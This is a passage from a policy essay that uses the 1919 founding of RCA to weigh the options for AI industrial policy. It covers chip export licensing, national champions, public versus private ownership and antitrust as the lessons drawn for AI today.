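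Pooling itself would do less for AI, because no agreement could release a large stock of blocked technology as the 1920 cross-licence did in radio. Radio companies were stuck because each owned patents that the others needed, and an owner can license a patent while still using the invention. The scarce inputs in AI are chips, skilled staff and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Two companies can't both use the same chip at full capacity or employ the same engineer full time. Weights are easy to copy, but a company that shared them would be giving away its main product and creating another place from which somebody could steal them.

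The largest difference is that Hooper and his colleagues wanted more radio, under American control, and weren't trying to stop RCA from building something harmful. A government worried about dangerous AI models needs the power to inspect them, delay their release or forbid certain uses, and the owners' nationality does little to give it those powers.

The Navy's request for tubes on merchant ships was the nearest thing to a safety demand in the RCA story, and RCA was slow to meet it. Interference between stations was closer to a harm that spreads to other people, and it needed general rules. The Radio Act of 1927 gave regulators power over every station, whoever owned it. That law is a more useful precedent for AI safety than RCA, though Reason notes that it also drove many small operators off the air and helped the large networks, including RCA's.

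### Who is in America's old position?

In 1919 the United States relied on foreigners for an essential service. Countries that buy their chips and models from abroad are in that position today. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal that allows tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to go to Qatar. Washington can also restrict such access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting conditions. A Brazilian company therefore needs Washington's permission to import chips that an American competitor meeting those conditions can bring into Brazil without a licence.

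An official in Brasília could reasonably sympathise with Hooper's complaints about Marconi, but Hooper could turn to General Electric, which had a world-leading product. Most countries that depend on foreign AI have no such company, so a government that creates a national champion still has to find it something to sell. China is closer to the America of 1919, since it has capable AI developers of its own and relies on foreign suppliers for the best chips.

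Many of the others look more like Argentina and Brazil in 1921, which had no seat on the board of the consortium that RCA and the Europeans formed to serve them. But American and Chinese suppliers are competing for buyers today, which gives those buyers an advantage that the consortium had removed in South America. Stan cites Chinese state media reports that Beijing cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax in October to take their models overseas. A country without a company like General Electric may gain more by keeping several suppliers interested than by founding its own version of RCA.

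### How each side could use the case

Supporters of public-private partnership can point to RCA's speed. A year after the armistice, it had taken over American Marconi without the government buying any shares. Transatlantic messages became cheaper within months, though American Marconi might have cut prices too. CSIS adds that government backing can attract private investors and supply patient capital where foreign rivals have state support. RCA is weak evidence for this, because its corporate shareholders were rich enough to fund the company themselves.

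Supporters of partnership also have to explain why the Navy lost its influence so quickly. The Navy gave its help before getting any binding promises about tubes, patents or competition, so it had little left to bargain with. CSIS advises governments to settle such terms in advance, and the RCA case supports that advice far better than it supports buying shares. In the exports programme, the government should ask for commitments before a group gets financing and faster licence reviews.

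Supporters of public ownership can cite the same failure. The Navy had trained operators, bought patents, protected manufacturers from lawsuits and encouraged the companies to settle their disputes, but private shareholders got the votes and the profits. If the government had held half the shares, as Sanders now proposes for AI companies, Young could hardly have brought in Westinghouse without consulting it, and the public would have owned half of one of the century's major electronics firms.

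It is less clear that government ownership would have produced better decisions. The Navy and other departments disagreed about radio policy, and a vote on the board would not have settled which of them spoke for the government. A half share of the monopoly's profits would also have given the Treasury a reason to protect the monopoly. The government could bring its 1930 antitrust suit more easily because it did not own part of RCA. Daniels's plan for a full naval monopoly carried a further risk, because the Navy would have built its system around very long waves in 1919, just before short waves and vacuum tubes overtook them.

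R Street argues that officials who back particular companies end up protecting them, and that firms learn to please politicians when they should be improving their products. It does not mention RCA, but opponents of both approaches could add the case to its list. RCA and its partners did use their position to shut out rivals, and broadcasting, the most valuable use of radio, came largely from amateurs and from a company outside the original plan. Reason also describes how federal regulators moved FM radio to a different part of the spectrum in 1945 to make room for television. The move made every existing FM receiver obsolete and helped RCA, which had invested heavily in television. But according to a correction Reason published, other companies led the lobbying, so the move is poor evidence of a special favour to RCA.

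The case fits R Street's argument only in part. R Street's main examples are companies that governments partly owned. It argues that state backing let Deutsche Telekom resist competition and protect its old copper network, and that governments interfered in decisions at Airbus and Renault. RCA shut out rivals too, but the US government owned none of it and had little success in influencing it. The harm came from private contracts that the Navy had encouraged but could not control, and another arm of the government had to undo them through an antitrust suit. R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company, and antitrust law is such a rule. Opponents of state backing also need an answer to the problem Hooper faced in 1919. If the Navy had done nothing, the long-distance stations would have gone back to American Marconi, and General Electric would probably have sold it the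 alternators.
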